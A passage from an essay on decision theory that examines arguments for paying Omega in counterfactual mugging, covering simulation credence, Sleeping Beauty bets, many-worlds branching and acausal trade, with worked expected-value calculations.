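0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1.

Leong thought this was good advice for anyone who really met Omega, but that it didn't help us understand decisions. The advice also assumes that premise 2 has a 1 in 50 chance of being true, and a refuser who has heard no good argument for the premise may think the chance is lower.

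### Being the simulation

If Omega predicts by running a conscious simulation, an agent that hears "tails" may be that simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads. This was the 2025 reply to MacAskill's Bomb case, and Demski also suggested it to justify paying without believing that counterfactual selves exist.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Paying earns the real agent $10,000 if the agent is the simulation, and costs the real agent $100 if it is not. If the agent wants the real agent to have money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as taking the box in Identical Rooms.

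This is the same figure as the prior average, but now both possibilities are open. An updateful agent can accept the calculation, and so can a causal one, because the simulation's choice causes Omega to award the prize. A much weaker suspicion would do as well. If the agent's credence that it is the simulation is s, paying is worth

$10,000s − $100(1 − s),

which is positive whenever s is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

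The two figures match only because Omega runs one simulation. A LessWrong reader imagined that Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives back only $100 on heads, but runs two simulations on heads. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the three values paying at

⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33.

Yet the prior average is a loss of 50 cents, and an agent that often plays this game can expect to lose money. The reader's opponent replied that both simulations have to pay to earn the one prize, so neither can claim all of it. If each claims $50, paying is worth about −$0.33 and the agent refuses. That gives the right answer, but the agent now needs a rule for dividing credit among its copies as well as a rule for guessing which copy it is.

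As in Bomb, the argument fails if Omega studies the agent's brain instead of simulating it. It also fails if the simulation is too crude to have experiences like the agent's. If the agent is sure that Omega creates no simulation that the agent could be, it gives zero credence to being simulated and refuses to pay.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that there is also a conflict with Omega's honesty, because the simulation hears "tails" when the coin has landed heads. If Omega never says anything false, even to a simulation, then anyone who hears "tails" is real. A defender could say that feeding a sentence to a simulation isn't asserting it. But then the agent can't rely on Omega's honesty to know that the coin landed tails, as the agent in Nesov's story could.

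*SUDT*, a LessWrong post on updateless choice, argues for counting the other branch without assuming conscious simulations. Even if no version of you experiences the heads world, the version that would have experienced it still exists as a Turing machine, an abstract description of a computation, and its choices affect the real world. This could explain why choices in different branches are linked. But a conscious agent that sees tails can tell it isn't an unconscious computation, so it still knows which branch it is in and needs another reason to care about heads.

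The simulation doesn't have to be Omega's. In another case from the same LessWrong discussion, Omega predicts without simulating anyone, but you have a penniless friend called Bill. If the coin lands heads, Bill makes a simulated copy of you and has it hear that the coin landed tails. When you hear "tails", you can no longer tell how the coin landed. An evidential agent that thinks heads and tails equally likely gets $4,950 again and pays, because its paying is a sign that Omega predicted it would. A causal agent refuses, because Bill's copy can't affect Omega's prize, and so paying is worth

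0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50.

Bill doesn't change the coin's odds or anyone's prize, so the prior average is the same with or without him. But his involvement can make an updateful evidential agent pay instead of refusing, because the agent no longer knows that heads didn't happen.

The remaining assumption is that a simulation cares whether the real agent gets $10,000. If it cares only about itself and simulated dollars are worthless to it, paying is again worth −$50, and the agent refuses. One defender of the argument answered that "what is best for me" should mean what is best for anyone with my identity. His opponent cared about physical continuity, and wouldn't want to be thrown into the sun even if someone then simulated him perfectly.

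Omega can also simulate a version of the agent that reasons in the same way but has a different goal. Suppose the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated version wants staplers. An agent that finds it wants paperclips then knows it is real, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent might still treat its choice as evidence of what the simulated version does.

When all the assumptions hold, this ordinary calculation replaces premise 2. But once the agent is certain that it is real, it no longer has a reason to pay, even though the prior average is still $4,950.

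### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The fourth motive comes from the difficulty of counting copies. An updateful agent that might have copies needs anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that it exists and from where it finds itself. An updateless agent can choose its policy without working out which copy it is. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* treats anthropic reasoning as dubious and argues that most of the force of the case for updateless decision theory comes from avoiding it.

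*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a case from the philosopher Rachael Briggs that shows what can go wrong. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking she can take another, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

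The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50, so she takes it. On one common method, Beauty gives heads a probability of one third when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she is also an evidential agent, she expects to choose the same way at both wakings on tails, and so counts $12 in winnings there. Taking the second bet is then worth

⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12 = $1.67.

She takes that one too. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12, so she ends up $2 poorer either way.

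DiGiovanni doesn't think this shows that Beauty updated wrongly. If she can commit on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she is no longer choosing between whole plans once she wakes, and the second bet looks good given what she now believes. He compares this to being "born into" counterfactual mugging with no chance to commit. He also cites a case of Vincent Conitzer's in which an evidential agent that hardly updates on its position can suffer a sure loss too.

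DiGiovanni's answer is harder to accept for Beauty than for Nesov's agent, because Beauty loses in every branch. A sure loss is a reason to reconsider how she combines her beliefs and her choices. Nesov's agent already knows which branch it is in and suffers no such loss by refusing. DiGiovanni says he can't call someone wrong for accepting as "a bedrock principle" that choices should be best according to some prior. But he sees no motivation for the principle once the agent has left the earlier standpoint, since the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

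### If heads happens somewhere else

If many-worlds is true and a quantum coin gives heads and tails equal weight, people who pay on tails average $4,950 across worlds that all exist. Nesov's deterministic coin prevents this. If heads has a share m of the total weight, the average is

$10,000m − $100(1 − m),

and with a negligible m that is almost exactly −$100. Nesov adds that the agent doesn't care about the few worlds where the result was different, but even an agent that cared about every world in proportion to its weight would refuse.

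With a quantum coin, the agent on tails still needs to care about the agent on heads. Nate Soares, a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discusses how two such agents are related in comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Suppose Carlsmith tosses a quantum coin and covers it with his hand. Soares thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether he is the Joe who will see heads or the Joe who will see tails, because both later people come from the same earlier one, and until he looks, no further fact makes him one of them. Soares would say the same if the coin were 99.99999 per cent biased towards heads.

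This makes it natural to care about both successors before looking. But Soares also says that once they have seen different results, each can use "me" to refer only to itself, and Nesov's agent has already seen tails. On his account, the two still share a decision algorithm, which is much less than a whole person but governs what both of them do. The shared algorithm supports the link between paying on tails and being rewarded on heads, but it gives the person on tails no reason to want the other to be rich.

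David Wallace, a defender of many-worlds, has argued that agency would be impossible in a branching universe if people's later selves generally abandoned their earlier aims. He concedes that isolated cases might not be irrational, and refusing Omega once would be an isolated case. A critic replies that people in ordinary life often have concerns they know their future selves won't share, and that nobody thinks them irrational for it.

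Nesov's deterministic coin is compatible with some views on which other worlds are real. *SUDT* considers the possibility that all mathematically possible experiences exist, in which case somebody experiences heads whatever kind of coin Omega uses. Some people add that probabilities measure how much we care about each of these worlds. On this combined view, an agent that sees tails learns where it is, but cares about the heads branch as much as before. If it gave the two branches equal weight before the toss, it still does so afterwards, and therefore pays Omega.

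This view justifies using the prior average after the coin has landed, and it does so without appealing to how large the average is. But a refuser would have to accept that all these worlds exist, care impartially about the people in them, and treat prior probabilities as a measure of that care. DiGiovanni rejects the first and last of these. He doesn't think our puzzlement about why the world is as it is shows that there are other worlds, and when he forms beliefs he doesn't seem to be deciding how much to care. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* also questions, in a footnote, whether concern for a world that exists is concern for a counterfactual. If heads happened somewhere, an agent that pays gives up $100 so that a real person can have $10,000.

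The view also doesn't extend easily to muggings that depend on a digit of pi, since there is no possible world in which the digit is different. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested extending it through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each act on an agreement they can work out separately. An agent that knows the 100th digit is odd could bargain with one that doesn't know. The second agent still has to take seriously a third one that knows the digit is even, so by bargaining with the second, the first would indirectly take account of the third's interests. But the first agent has to want a bargain with someone who knows less than it does, and an agent that refuses to pay Omega after working out the digit has no more reason to want that bargain than to pay.
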